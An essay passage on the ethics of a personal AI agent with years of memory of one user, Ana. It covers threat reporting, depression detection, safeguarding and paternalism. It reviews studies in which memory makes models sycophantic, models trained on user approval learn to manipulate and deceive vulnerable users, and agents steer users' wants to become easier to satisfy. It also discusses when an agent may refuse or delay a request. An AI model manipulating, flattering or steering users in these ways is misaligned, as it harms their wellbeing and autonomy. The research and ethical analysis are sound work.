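An estate agent drowns in chapter fourteen of Ana's novel, which her AI agent has read. Ana asks the AI how long a body could lie in a reservoir before anyone found it. A detector that reads only this message has good reason to flag it, but the AI can tell that she is probably asking for the novel.

Context can also make a harmless user look dangerous. After a phone call with her husband, Ana writes at midnight that she could kill him. The agent's memory contains six years of quarrels, his new address, his working hours and a question about the dose at which her tablets become toxic. Someone who already suspected her could read these facts as a plan to kill him, though she asked about the tablets because she was afraid of taking two by mistake. A memory store holds so much about a person that someone can find some support in it for almost any theory about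 them.

The agent's memory can still reveal a real danger that no single conversation shows. If Ana's threats became more specific over several weeks while she bought a weapon and cancelled her appointments for the following month, the agent might be the only observer who could see all of this. But a user planning violence can exploit the same memory by describing the plan as a novel for months beforehand, or avoid it by opening a new account, as the Tumbler Ridge killer did.

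Long context therefore helps most with ordinary users who are telling the truth, and it would probably prevent many false alarms. It is less reliable for detecting the few who want to deceive the agent. No published study seems to have measured either effect for an agent with years of memory.

### Who should make the report?

Ana's agent could contact the police itself, within seconds and with more context than any reviewer has. But it may have misread that context, and the same fault in the model would produce similar false reports about thousands of people. Someone else could also type a threat on Ana's unlocked laptop. The police would have nobody to question about the reasons for the report, and Ana could hold nobody responsible for it except a company whose staff had never seen it.

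A reviewer at the provider can question the agent's interpretation, consult a specialist and take responsibility for the decision. But the review also breaches Ana's confidence, because a stranger reads what she wrote. If the reviewer needs her full history to understand one sentence, the review could expose more of her life than the report would.

The agent should first ask Ana what she meant, as a sensible friend would. Most alarms about people like her could end there, with an embarrassed explanation or a conversation about the phone call. If her answer still leaves a serious and specific threat to someone, the agent should report it to trained reviewers, with the messages that support the alarm and those that count against it. It should leave out her debt and her mother's dementia. The reviewers can ask for more if they need it, and only they should decide whether to contact the police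 or warn her husband.

A legal duty to protect should apply once those reviewers conclude that a named or identifiable person is in serious danger. The provider is then in much the same position as Poddar's psychologist, and Bok's reasons for silence no longer apply. Courts should be slower to adopt the other half of *Tarasoff*, which makes therapists liable for dangers they should have recognised. Courts can judge therapists by professional standards, but there are hardly any for predicting violence from a memory store. A provider that feared liability for every threat it missed would have good reason to search everyone's history and report even doubtful cases, since users would suffer most of the harm from its mistakes.

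A provider can escape the narrower duty by never looking. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring a basic system for handling alarms and publishing how many referrals turn out to be wrong. They should also require providers to explain the exception before users start to confide, as therapists commonly do at a first appointment. Some users will say less as a result, and the agent might have talked a few of them out of violence.

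## What does care require when the agent sees what the user cannot?

Sometimes Ana herself is the person in danger. Over five weeks she has stopped work on her novel, cancelled three lunches and started writing to the agent at three in the morning. The pharmacy's emails show that she hasn't collected her last antidepressant prescription. When the agent offered to rebook a lunch, she replied that she was just tired from looking at flats. Her memory store records a very similar month two years ago, shortly before a bad depression.

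Ana hasn't made the connection. Her doctor sees her twice a year, and her sister knows only about the lunches, so the agent may be the only one with all the relevant information.

For Lange, the duty of care requires finding out when something needs doing, as well as doing it competently. A doctor who chooses the right drug but never checks on the patient afterwards has met only the second requirement.

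### The duty to know

Lange is mainly concerned with harm that builds up slowly. A user prone to delusions can lose touch with reality over several weeks if an assistant keeps confirming their false beliefs. A lonely user can come to depend on the assistant and withdraw from other people. Users read one conversation at a time and may never notice the change, but a provider can find the pattern in data from many users. Lange concludes that the provider has an "obligation to know". A provider that could detect such a pattern but doesn't look has already breached this obligation, even if nobody could have prevented the harm.

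Without such a duty, the provider that investigated least would be the safest from blame. Courts usually award damages for carelessness only when it has caused a loss, so Ana might have nothing to sue for. But Lange is describing what a provider should build, including monitoring across its users, thresholds that catch gradual drift, and written procedures for responding. The duty covers only reasonable inquiry. A provider might exaggerate the cost of monitoring to avoid doing it, so Lange wants independent reviewers to check its cost estimates and be free to publish what they find.

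Lange also concedes that the obligation gives the provider power over the user, because detecting what Ana can't see requires observing her more closely. A provider that searched everyone's messages for signs of depression would have a list of depressed people. Advertisers would pay for that list, and a lawyer for Ana's husband could ask a court for her entry.

Lange accepts that a design chosen to protect privacy limits what care can require. But a provider may not choose a design to avoid learning what it ought to know, and then cite privacy as the reason. He would tell the two cases apart by the provider's documented reasons. That is a weak test, since a company can have both motives and write down the better one. A more useful test would be whether the provider used the least intrusive method that would have told it what it needed to know.

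A provider can often test its agent without using Ana's file, by inventing users or paying volunteers to share their conversations. It doesn't need to know that Ana is ill to find out whether its agents give worse advice in the sixth year than in the first. Her own agent already reads her messages to answer them, so it can notice a change without anyone else reading them. Some rare harms will still appear only in real conversations, and looking for those still conflicts with privacy. Ana can also decide part of this herself. If she doesn't let the agent store health information, she gets more privacy but less care, because the agent can't compare this month with the one two years ago.

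### What memory does to advice

An agent that notices a problem doesn't help Ana if it then tells her what she wants to hear, and there is good evidence that memory makes this more likely. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

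Without information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time. A memory profile of the student raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. For the three models that got worse, the students' full conversations had a much smaller effect of 2 to 12 points. So the condensed profile, or the instruction to personalise that came with it, seems to have contributed more to the increase than the information itself.

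*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases. The median model failed 53% of the cases in which it should have ignored an irrelevant memory, and 97% of the sycophancy cases, in which a stored belief could sway an answer that should have been objective. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed 4% and 59% respectively. A model could use helpful memories well and still be sycophantic. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of the cases in which memory was supposed to help, but all the sycophancy cases.

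These figures don't show how often Ana's agent would flatter her, because Pulipaka and colleagues found their cases with a search program that was rewarded for making models fail. They also counted a case as failed if even one of three answers was bad. If the three answers were independent, a 53% failure rate would mean that about 22% of single answers were bad, and 97% would mean about 69%. Those rates are still poor, but they come from questions selected for difficulty.

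*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause. In its test, MIST, a simulated user expresses a mistaken belief to an assistant, and a model later answers a question on the same subject. The model sees either the whole earlier conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory system extracted from it. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistaken belief in 5.7% of cases when it saw the whole conversation and in 41.2% when it saw only notes from the memory system Mem0. On science and medicine, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

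Bensal and colleagues trace much of the effect to the extraction step, which tends to record what the user believed and drop the assistant's correction. When the simulated user had accepted the correction, Mem0's rate on the moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Suppose the agent had suggested to Ana in April that her tiredness might be more than tiredness, and she hadn't accepted this. If the notes say only "Ana is tired from flat-hunting", the agent will read her explanation as a fact in May.

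Better notes won't prevent every error, because an agent can misuse accurate memories. *MemSyco-Bench*, by Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents use memories at the right times and in the right way. With the small model Qwen3-8B and three common memory systems, 61% to 62% of the errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. In *MemAdapter*, by Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026), a model's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.3% when it was given only true and relevant memories. The paper gives the example of a user who is a cardiologist. An agent can reasonably use more technical language with this user, but it shouldn't favour the treatment the user prefers when the patient's results support another.

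One reason may be that models pay too much attention to the notes. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured attention inside several models and found that retrieved memories received more than twice as much as the user's question, after adjusting for length.

### What reduces the flattery

The most promising fix is to keep both sides of the conversation. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of what the user and the assistant had each said, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model's recall on a separate test improved slightly. They warn that their summaries cannot reconcile old claims with new ones, so the benefit may shrink as the history grows. That is a serious limitation for an agent with six years of history.

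Simple instructions are less reliable. Xiang and colleagues told a model to use memories only when appropriate. The instruction helped when a memory conflicted with the evidence, but made the model 13 to 21 points worse at using memories it should have used. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy in every setup, so Ana can't protect herself by telling her agent to think again.

Filtering has a similar drawback. Pulipaka and colleagues cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% with a very strict filter on which memories reached the model, but the model then failed 97% of the cases in which memory would have helped. For Ana, that would be little better than having memory switched off. Ning and colleagues use a more selective method, in which the model works out before answering what each memory could and couldn't justify in different situations, then limits how it uses that memory in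 the present one. On the PersistBench cases, this reduced sycophancy failures from roughly 80% to between 51% and 59%, depending on the memory system.

None of these methods fully solves the problem, but a provider can run all of the tests without reading any customer's messages, so privacy is no excuse for not knowing how its agent performs.

### Distress that arrives in pieces

People often mention that they aren't coping while asking for help with something else. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested six models on such conversations. Three community mental health support workers helped them write signs of depression, psychosis and domestic abuse into a chat about everyday tasks such as cooking pasta. The user gave five signs, either all in the twenty-first message or one at a time along the way, in remarks such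 as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". The support workers also decided what kind of reply each case needed, from gently suggesting support to addressing the user's safety before the task.

The support workers expected almost the same response whether the signs came together or were spread out. GPT-5.5 met their standard in 59% of conversations when the signs came together and 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met it in 3% to 6% of conversations with spread-out signs. The two Claude models did much better. Opus 5 fell from 97% to 87% when the signs were spread out, and Sonnet 5 fell from 68% to 59%.

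GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers usually wanted something firmer. Peart and colleagues tested the models without memory or the extra instructions that commercial assistants receive. A memory system might help by bringing scattered signs together, or it might store the lunches under "social" and the prescription under "health" and never connect them.

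They suggest that developers' rules may explain part of the difference between models. Under OpenAI's rules, a model must never override what the user has asked for, while under Anthropic's, Claude should volunteer information the user would want. They can't confirm this from their data. But a rule that keeps a shopping agent obedient could easily make it overlook a user's passing mention that she has stopped eating.

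A model can recognise a crisis and still respond inadequately. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the cases where a model recognised every sign of a crisis, it left out a necessary step, such as naming the right crisis service. Models can also back down when the user pushes back. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which simulated conversations with adolescents, this raised failures over diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 points. Ana is an adult, but she has already pushed back once, over the lunches.

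An agent that has known someone for years may also develop what *TherapyProbe* (2026) calls "crisis fatigue". After many sessions about distress, a chatbot starts to treat it as routine and fails to notice it getting worse. Ana has sent her agent sad messages at night for six years, so another one may not stand out.

### When the agent becomes the one she turns to

Ana may be writing to the agent at three in the morning because nobody else is awake, and the conversation can help her. Peart and colleagues cite a British survey of people who had used chatbots for their mental health. In it, 66% found them beneficial and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis, but 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide. An agent that sent every unhappy user to a helpline would fail many of the people it now helps.

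The worry is that the agent gradually replaces other people in the user's life. In a four-week trial with 981 participants, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, those who used an AI assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. As *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) explains, the trial assigned people to different kinds of conversation and voice, but they chose how much to use the assistant. Lonelier people may have chosen to use it more, so the result doesn't prove that using it made people lonelier.

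Experiments that vary how the assistant behaves give better evidence of cause. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI designed to seek a relationship increased users' attachment, including their sadness when conversations ended, even as they found it less appealing over time. That pattern isn't necessarily unhealthy, since novelty also fades in good friendships. Peart and colleagues describe a more troubling result from a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults. People assigned a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, so flattery seems to make people rely more on an assistant that gives worse advice.

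People can also become dependent on chatbots that aren't companion apps. Very few of the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) used chatbots for companionship, yet some described emotional effects of depending on one. Relying on an agent for train times is harmless, and so is some late-night conversation. Ana's reliance becomes a concern when her other relationships shrink as it grows, and her agent can see both in her calendar. A provider that earns more when she talks longer has a conflict of interest, but an agent that cares about Ana should clearly try to get the lunches rebooked.

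### What should the agent do about Ana?

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill opposed it but allowed an exception in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the passer-by should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think.

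Ana may be in danger, but the agent doesn't know that she is relapsing. She may have changed pharmacies, and her divorce could explain her poor sleep. The agent could stay silent, say something gentle, refuse to help with a risky decision, or contact somebody. How far it may go depends partly on whether she has agreed to this kind of help in advance. Some psychiatric services already help patients write a crisis plan while they are well, listing their early warning signs and the people to call. An agent could offer to do the same when nothing seems wrong.

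Ana can't make a choice about a pattern she hasn't noticed, so saying nothing is less respectful than it looks. A friend might wait a few days before mentioning it, though probably not five weeks, and a doctor who knew about the uncollected prescription would ask about it. The agent should stay silent if Ana has told it not to comment on her moods. She is entitled to that, even if it's unwise, until there is a sign that her life is in danger.

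The agent could gently tell her that she hasn't collected her prescription, that she has been up most nights, and that something similar happened two years ago. It should then ask whether she would like help booking an appointment. It should describe what it has noticed and leave the diagnosis to her doctor. This respects her autonomy better than silence does, because it gives her the facts and leaves the decision to her. A good friend would do roughly the same, preferably in private and not in the middle of another task.

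Even if Ana never agreed to such remarks, saying this once is a reasonable default, provided that she can turn such remarks off and the agent doesn't repeat it every morning. Lange thinks a provider breaches good faith when it redesigns an assistant around its own view of what is good for users, even if that view is correct. He adds that the provider is making a judgement when it decides whether a person has failed to notice something or simply prefers it that way, and that outsiders should be able to review that judgement. Both are good reasons to ask Ana beforehand, but most people never open a settings page, and an unwanted remark would irritate her only briefly.

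If she says she's fine, the agent should accept that it may be wrong, but it shouldn't pretend it saw nothing. Its notes should record what it said and what she answered. If the signs get stronger, it should raise the subject again, more firmly.

**Refusing to help.** Suppose Ana then asks the agent to accept her husband's latest offer because she can't face arguing any more. The offer would give up most of her share of the house, she is in debt, and she may regret accepting for years. But depression doesn't by itself remove the right to decide. English law presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision doesn't prove otherwise. A good lawyer would tell her plainly that the offer is poor, ask her to sleep on it, and follow her instructions if she still wanted to accept.

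The agent should do much the same. It can point out that the acceptance may be impossible to undo, draft a two-line message to her lawyer, and offer to hold the reply until the afternoon. It should delay longer only if she has agreed in advance, perhaps to a rule that it sends nothing about the divorce between midnight and breakfast. Refusing outright would leave her without help when she has the least energy to manage alone, and she could still send the email herself. The agent is justified in refusing when the help itself would be dangerous. If she asks how many of her tablets would be fatal, the agent shouldn't answer, and should turn to her safety at once.

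If the agent called Ana's sister, it would reveal Ana's illness, and perhaps the separation too. Ana's doctor wouldn't call her sister about an uncollected prescription, and the agent shouldn't either. A friend might, but a friend would know the sister, could hear how Ana sounded, and would have to face Ana afterwards. The agent can instead offer to help Ana write to her sister, which gets her the same support and leaves the decision to her.

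An immediate danger to Ana's life calls for a different response. Doctors will break a confidence to prevent a death, and the agent should urge her to call an emergency service, stay on the subject, and alert the provider's trained reviewers if she doesn't respond. It should rely on clear signs, such as a stated plan, rather than its own forecast, because even professionals predict suicide badly. Peart and colleagues cite figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, of whom 88% had been judged at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. These figures are a reason to take Ana seriously well before an emergency, but they give little support for calling her family because the agent predicts one.

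If Ana has named a contact and described when to use it, the agent may act sooner, because it is carrying out her decision. It should check that the decision still stands, because she set up the agent six years ago and the emergency contact she chose then was probably her husband.

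## Whose wishes should the agent serve as the user changes?

Many entries in the agent's memory, including Ana's emergency contact, were right when she made them but are now out of date. Six years ago she wanted to stay married, publish a novel and live near her office. An agent that still served those wishes would be working for the person she was then. But following whatever she wants this evening is also a problem, because the agent has spent six years influencing her wishes through the films it suggests, the friends it reminds her to call and the chapters it praises.

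*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer, so they don't allow for later changes in the user or in society. Even current preferences are hard to identify. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide them into four layers: passing wants, practical goals, identity and values. Ana may want to have an easy evening, finish a chapter, be a writer and make something that lasts, all at once. Most of the agent's evidence is about her passing wants, because she acts on them every night.

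Some apparent changes mean very little. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices in every session for up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same question about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. For the least stable participants, models trained on one session's answers usually became less accurate over time. Some of these people may have been reconsidering their principles and others may have been tired, but it wasn't possible to tell which from their choices alone.

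The same is true when Ana doesn't open her novel for five weeks. She may be getting depressed again, she may have decided she doesn't want to write it, or the agent may have filled her evenings with something easier.

### A model in which wants can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows formally why a fixed target fails. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that takes one action after another. Each action changes the state of the world and earns a score from a reward function. The agent seeks the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. The reward function stays the same throughout.

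Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step *t*, the agent's action *a* affects the probabilities of both the next state of the world, *s*, and the next θ:

(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) → (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

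Each θ has its own reward function, R, so Ana at forty and Ana at forty-six can give the same evening different scores. Before adding up the scores, a designer has to choose whose to use. Two obvious choices are:

total by her wants at the time = Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

total by her starting wants = Σ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ the person could reach. They say an agent influences a person's wants if those wants develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing.

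### Three years of Ana's novel

Suppose the agent can do one of two things over the next three years. It can support Ana's writing by keeping her evenings free and asking about chapter twelve, which leaves her wants as they are. Or it can steer her towards easy entertainment by having a new series ready whenever she sits down. In that case, she is a little disappointed in the first year, but then she comes to love the series and loses interest in her book.

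| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, by her starting wants or her wants at the time | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Steering, by her wants at the time | 4 | 9 | 9 | 22 |
| Steering, by her starting wants | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

An agent that maximises momentary satisfaction will steer Ana, because steering her gives a total of 22 and not steering her gives 18. Asking her in the third year wouldn't reveal a problem, because she really would be satisfied. The agent would steer her even if it planned only two years ahead, since 4 + 9 is already more than 6 + 6. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases where a person has one of two possible sets of wants and can't return to the first after moving to the second. If the second set is easier to satisfy in the long run, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always create it.

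An agent loyal to her starting wants reaches the opposite answer, 18 against 8, and supports the novel. That seems right unless Ana gives up the novel for good reasons. She might realise in the second year that she was writing it to impress her husband, and that she would rather teach. The agent would still score her life by the old ambition, urge her to work on chapter twelve, and try to revive the ambition if it could. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

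An agent that serves her original wishes could also lead her into a life she would hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life would make him miserable. An agent serving that ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and then keep him in that life.

We can't even tell from the numbers that steering is wrong. Suppose the agent had steered Ana towards a choir instead of the series. She finds the first year awkward, then comes to love it, though judged by what she wanted at the start, the rehearsals take evenings away from the book. The scores could be the same, yet most people would say the agent had done her a favour. Carroll and colleagues likewise found that they could reverse the intuitive verdict on one of their examples by changing the story but not the mathematics. The series must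 be worse than the choir because of how the agent brought about the change or because of what is worth wanting, and the totals include neither.

### Eight possible targets

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows influence people would object to or makes the agent too cautious to be useful.

| Objective | Whose wants count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Pays the agent to make the user easier to please |
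| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Locks the user in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the agent | Gives up on improving that course, and can still allow bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the agent may not alter how they develop | May allow almost nothing |
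| Myopic reward | The user's now, ignoring the future | Allows influence that pays off at once, and plans badly |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the user could come to have | May allow only inaction |

Final reward is worse for Ana than momentary satisfaction. Once she loves the series, she might look back and give the first year of steering a 7, which brings the total for steering to 25. Language models are usually trained by having people compare finished answers, which resembles final reward because people judge after the model has had a chance to persuade them. Recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward.

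A myopic agent considers only the first year, so it would support the novel, which scores 6 that year while the series scores 4. But if the series were gripping from the first episode and scored 7, the same agent would steer the user toward it.

Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD to avoid choosing between a person's possible selves. It accepts a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as inaction by every set of wants the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other policy can improve on by one set of wants without scoring lower by another. Suppose that leaving Ana alone scores 15 by her starting wants and 12 by the wants that steering would give her. Steering scores 8 and 25, so it fails by her starting wants. Support scores 18 by her starting wants but fails with a 9 by the others, because an Ana who loves her series would rather not hear about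 chapter twelve. Only inaction passes, so the agent would have to stop helping her write. It is strange for that to depend on wants she would have only if the agent had already steered her.

Kanwal and Tran's general complaint is that an agent with this objective would often do nothing in real cases. Doing nothing is also hard to define for an agent that already runs someone's calendar. If Ana's agent suddenly stopped sending her reminders, that would change her life too.

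### What happens with users

Lange counts the incentive to make users easier to satisfy among the dangers users can't protect themselves against. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested a closely related danger by training language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A provider that checked average conversations could easily miss the manipulation. However, the simulated users may have been easier to read than real ones.

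Real people's tastes can also move against what training rewards. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, people at first found AI that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than AI that avoided one. After four weeks of short weekday conversations, the gap was 4 points. A provider that trains on first impressions would overestimate how much people will like this behaviour a month later. Letting the AI use earlier chats made no detectable difference to how much people liked it, although four weeks may be too short for memory to matter.

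These results suggest that looking further ahead helps with some kinds of influence and makes others worse. A longer trial would have revealed the fading appeal, but in Ana's example, looking further ahead makes steering attractive.

### What she would want on reflection

An agent might instead serve what Ana would want if she knew the facts and had thought them through. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a partial solution. It works when a person's wants change through learning. If Ana wants a flat by the river and doesn't know that the street floods, the agent should tell her, and it can reasonably expect her to want a different flat. It doesn't help much when she comes to care about something else. Ana wanted to write and now wants to teach, but she isn't better informed than she was, so more information won't show which wish the agent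 should serve.

Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint they call reflective endorsement. The agent may follow a course only if the person would still broadly support it at the end. By itself this repeats the flaw in final reward, since a successfully steered Ana endorses the steering. They therefore combine it with a limit on influence:

gap at time *t* = distance between her expected wants with the agent and under a baseline

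The gap must stay below a cap at every moment, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within a budget. Suppose Ana would write on 60% of her free evenings without the agent, and its steering reduces this to 50%, 30% and 10% in three successive years. The gaps are 10, 30 and 50 points, so a cap of 20 would stop the agent in the second year. Slower steering might stay under the cap but would eventually use up the budget.

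The cap would also stop the choir if it took her away from writing as quickly. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is poor for people whose wants come from addiction or discrimination. Nobody can know the baseline for one person after six years. But a provider could estimate it for groups of consenting users by randomly varying how often their agents make suggestions and comparing what the users later choose. That would show whether the agents tend to pull people away from their own projects, though not what had happened to Ana.

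Another of their constraints is easier to apply to one person. When the agent is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. If it can't tell whether Ana has abandoned the novel, it should keep the manuscript and ask before giving up her place in the writing group.

### The good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general assistant should be aligned with the norms of its role rather than with preferences. These norms are the standards people would expect a good assistant to meet. A good assistant isn't too sure it knows what someone wants, and it checks before applying a preference from one part of life to another. If a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know the best answer. It also lets the person's values grow and change, without manipulating them. The agent still has to learn Ana's preferences, but it uses them as information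 for doing its job rather than trying to maximise their satisfaction.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a way to remove an agent's incentive to steer its user. An agent that adds up rewards across every kind of task has a reason to get the user to ask for the easier kind. They propose that the agent compare outcomes only within a given sequence of tasks. Ana's agent could then prefer good help with chapter twelve to bad help, and a good film to a dull one, but it would have no preference between an evening of writing and an evening of films, so it would gain nothing by moving her from one to the other. They admit that nobody knows how to build this at scale.

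This approach fits the rest of the agent's position well. Fiduciary law doesn't require a solicitor to maximise a client's lifetime satisfaction either. The weakness is that the approach depends heavily on words such as "manipulating", and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to settle the details.

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating an AI system requires looking at its relationship with its user, in which each influences the other. They worry mainly about "social reward hacking", where a system uses social cues such as flattery or apparent affection to change what users want or perceive. This lengthens conversations or improves ratings but harms users' well-being, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

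Kirk and colleagues also describe two conflicts within one person that arise whichever target the agent serves. Serving Ana's present self may harm her future self, for example if the agent writes her difficult scenes for her and she gets worse at writing them. They suggest that systems could sometimes add friction, such as a small obstacle before giving help, so that people keep their skills. The second conflict is that when the agent's suggestions have shaped Ana's tastes, it is hard to say which choices are authentically hers. Kirk and colleagues don't offer a formula for either conflict, but they say systems should help users notice patterns they wouldn't endorse if they knew about them.

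So before the agent tries to change what Ana does, it should be able to tell her what it is doing and why. "You said you missed singing, and there's a choir on Tuesdays" passes this test easily. "I start an episode at eight because you complain less on those evenings" would probably make her angry. Honesty isn't enough, because the e-book experiment found that warning people doesn't reliably stop persuasion from working. The agent also needs a reason based on something she cares about, and it should accept her refusal.

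By this standard, the agent should support the novel while Ana wants to write it and ask her about it when she seems to have stopped. If she says she would rather teach, it should help her find a course. It can mention once that she felt differently last year, in case she has forgotten why, and then drop the matter.

### Earlier and later selves

Parfit offers a deeper reason for not tying an agent to someone's original wishes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character traits, and that this connection comes in degrees. Ana at seventy may have so little in common with Ana at forty that following the younger Ana's wishes would be like following a relative's.

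In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman expects to inherit great estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as gone. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man, which the older man has no power to release her from.

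Ana's agent could end up in the wife's position. Carroll and colleagues open with a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order some. People often call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released.

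His plan was reasonable because it covered one danger he had foreseen, lasted an afternoon and left him free afterwards. A psychiatric crisis plan can work the same way, with the patient asking in advance to be treated even if they later refuse. Ana's rule that the agent send nothing about the divorce between midnight and breakfast is similar, and the agent should follow it at one in the morning however firmly she objects. An instruction never to let her abandon the novel is more like the nobleman's, because it has no end and requires the agent to treat every future change of mind as corruption.

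Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that dividing a life into selves ignores the practical unity of a person. The Ana who pays off the debt is the same person who ran it up, and nobody else can live in her flat or sign her lease. The agent owes its duties to that one living person. While she has capacity, she should be able to cancel any standing instruction, though she may set a delay in advance. For Alice's diet, a day seems about right. The agent should remind her what she asked for, then cancel the instruction if she still wants it gone the next day.

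### If Ana loses capacity

Ana has watched her mother's dementia closely. One night she tells the agent that if she ever gets like that, she wants no treatment for anything that might kill her. Twenty-five years later, Ana has Alzheimer's disease and gets pneumonia. She no longer remembers the remark or the novel, and she plainly enjoys spending her afternoons watching the kind of series she once considered a waste of an evening.

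Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case. Margo was a real patient with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients’ values and preferences* recounts how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that, while competent, she had signed a document called an advance directive, refusing treatment for any other serious illness.

Dworkin thought Margo's carers should follow her directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry, from critical interests, which *Eudaimonia and well-being* says include the plans that give a person's life its overall shape. Margo could no longer form a view of her life as a whole, but on his account she still had the critical interests she had formed earlier. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* explains that he considered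 these more important than her experiential interests, so following the directive would be best for her and would also respect her autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser, an American legal scholar, thinks carers should consider the patient's current interests. Dignity and privacy may matter greatly to a competent adult but have no effect on the well-being of someone with severe dementia. Following the old document could seriously harm that person. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011) similarly argue that earlier wishes may become obsolete when illness has greatly changed someone's psychology and their autonomy can't return.

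The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a middle position held by the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines having values with being able to act on them, and dementia can take away the ability to act years before it takes away the values. Someone may still care about her family but be too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska thinks a person's present wishes keep their authority as long as she can value things, and that other people should help her act on them.

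That is a good description of what an agent could do for Ana. If she misses her sister and can't work the phone, the agent can place the call. In everyday matters it should serve Ana as she is now, which means putting the series on and not holding against her what she thought of such things at forty.

Her doctors and whoever has legal authority to speak for her should decide whether to treat the pneumonia. In the usual legal order, they follow an advance directive if there is one, otherwise what she would have decided, and if they can't tell, what is best for her. The agent should tell them about both her remark and her contented afternoons, without presenting the remark as a directive. In England, an advance refusal of life-saving treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and it loses its force if the person later does something clearly inconsistent with it. If Ana had signed one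 and confirmed it every year, Dworkin's argument would be much stronger, because there would be no doubt that she meant the refusal.

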